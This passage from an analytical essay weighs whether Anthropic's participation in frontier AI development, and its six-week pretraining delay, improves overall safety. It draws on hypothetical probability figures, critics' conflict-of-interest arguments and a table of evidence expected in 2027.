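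A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the disagreement with hypothetical figures. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and 60 per cent if another company does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of leading, taking part raises the overall chance by about 7 percentage points (a third of 20). If its example also raises the other companies' figure from 60 to 65 per cent, the total gain is 10 points. Anthropic's participation is then worthwhile only if speeding up the race lowers everyone's chances by less than 10 points.

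Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up other developers. The small gap between the leading companies suggests that others would soon have reached Anthropic's level without it, but the gap may be small partly because Anthropic's success pushed them to move faster. Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one, and if they all keep building for that reason, they will all race.

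Other critics doubt that a company can judge its own case fairly. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's concern about AI was not great enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observes that the company reportedly filed for the sale only days before it called for a slowdown in June. A conflict of interest is a good reason to want outside checks, but it does not make the argument for taking part wrong.

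The reader who gave the figures of 80 and 60 per cent thinks it rational for Anthropic to ask every company to slow down while refusing to stop alone. Amodei says the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. This position is consistent, but the promised benefit of a careful leader then depends on what the company does when caution puts it at a disadvantage. The six-week delay is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company believed the delay would set it back in a close race.

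Lifland accepts that an American company might have to keep developing AI if China refused to slow down, but would pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. On that view, a pause is valuable partly because of how other governments respond to it, and none of the estimated delays measure that response.

### What could be learned in 2027

The coming year should provide some evidence on each claim.

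| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The delay costs Anthropic only days | Its models keep improving at the usual pace through post-training | Progress stalls until the model whose pretraining starts in January is ready |
| Rivals carry on unchanged | OpenAI and Google gain about six weeks on Anthropic | They postpone training too, and cite Anthropic's example |
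| Chinese companies depend on American leaders | They fall further behind after American companies block distillation | They keep pace without access to American models |
| A careful leader makes others more careful | Rivals adopt waiting periods or outside evaluators voluntarily | Rivals match its speed but not its safety practices |

Some of these signs will be hard to interpret. The five gaps at release that Raschka lists range from 64 to 175 days, so a six-week change in a single release could easily be chance. If Washington tightens chip controls in the same months that American companies block distillation, either could explain why Chinese models fall behind. If Congress makes outside evaluators compulsory, as Amodei proposes, their adoption will no longer be evidence that Anthropic's example persuaded anyone.

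It should be easier to check whether Anthropic used the six weeks as it said it would. The company has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could report whether its security and alignment had reached the higher standard before pretraining began, without estimating what would have happened if pretraining had started in November.
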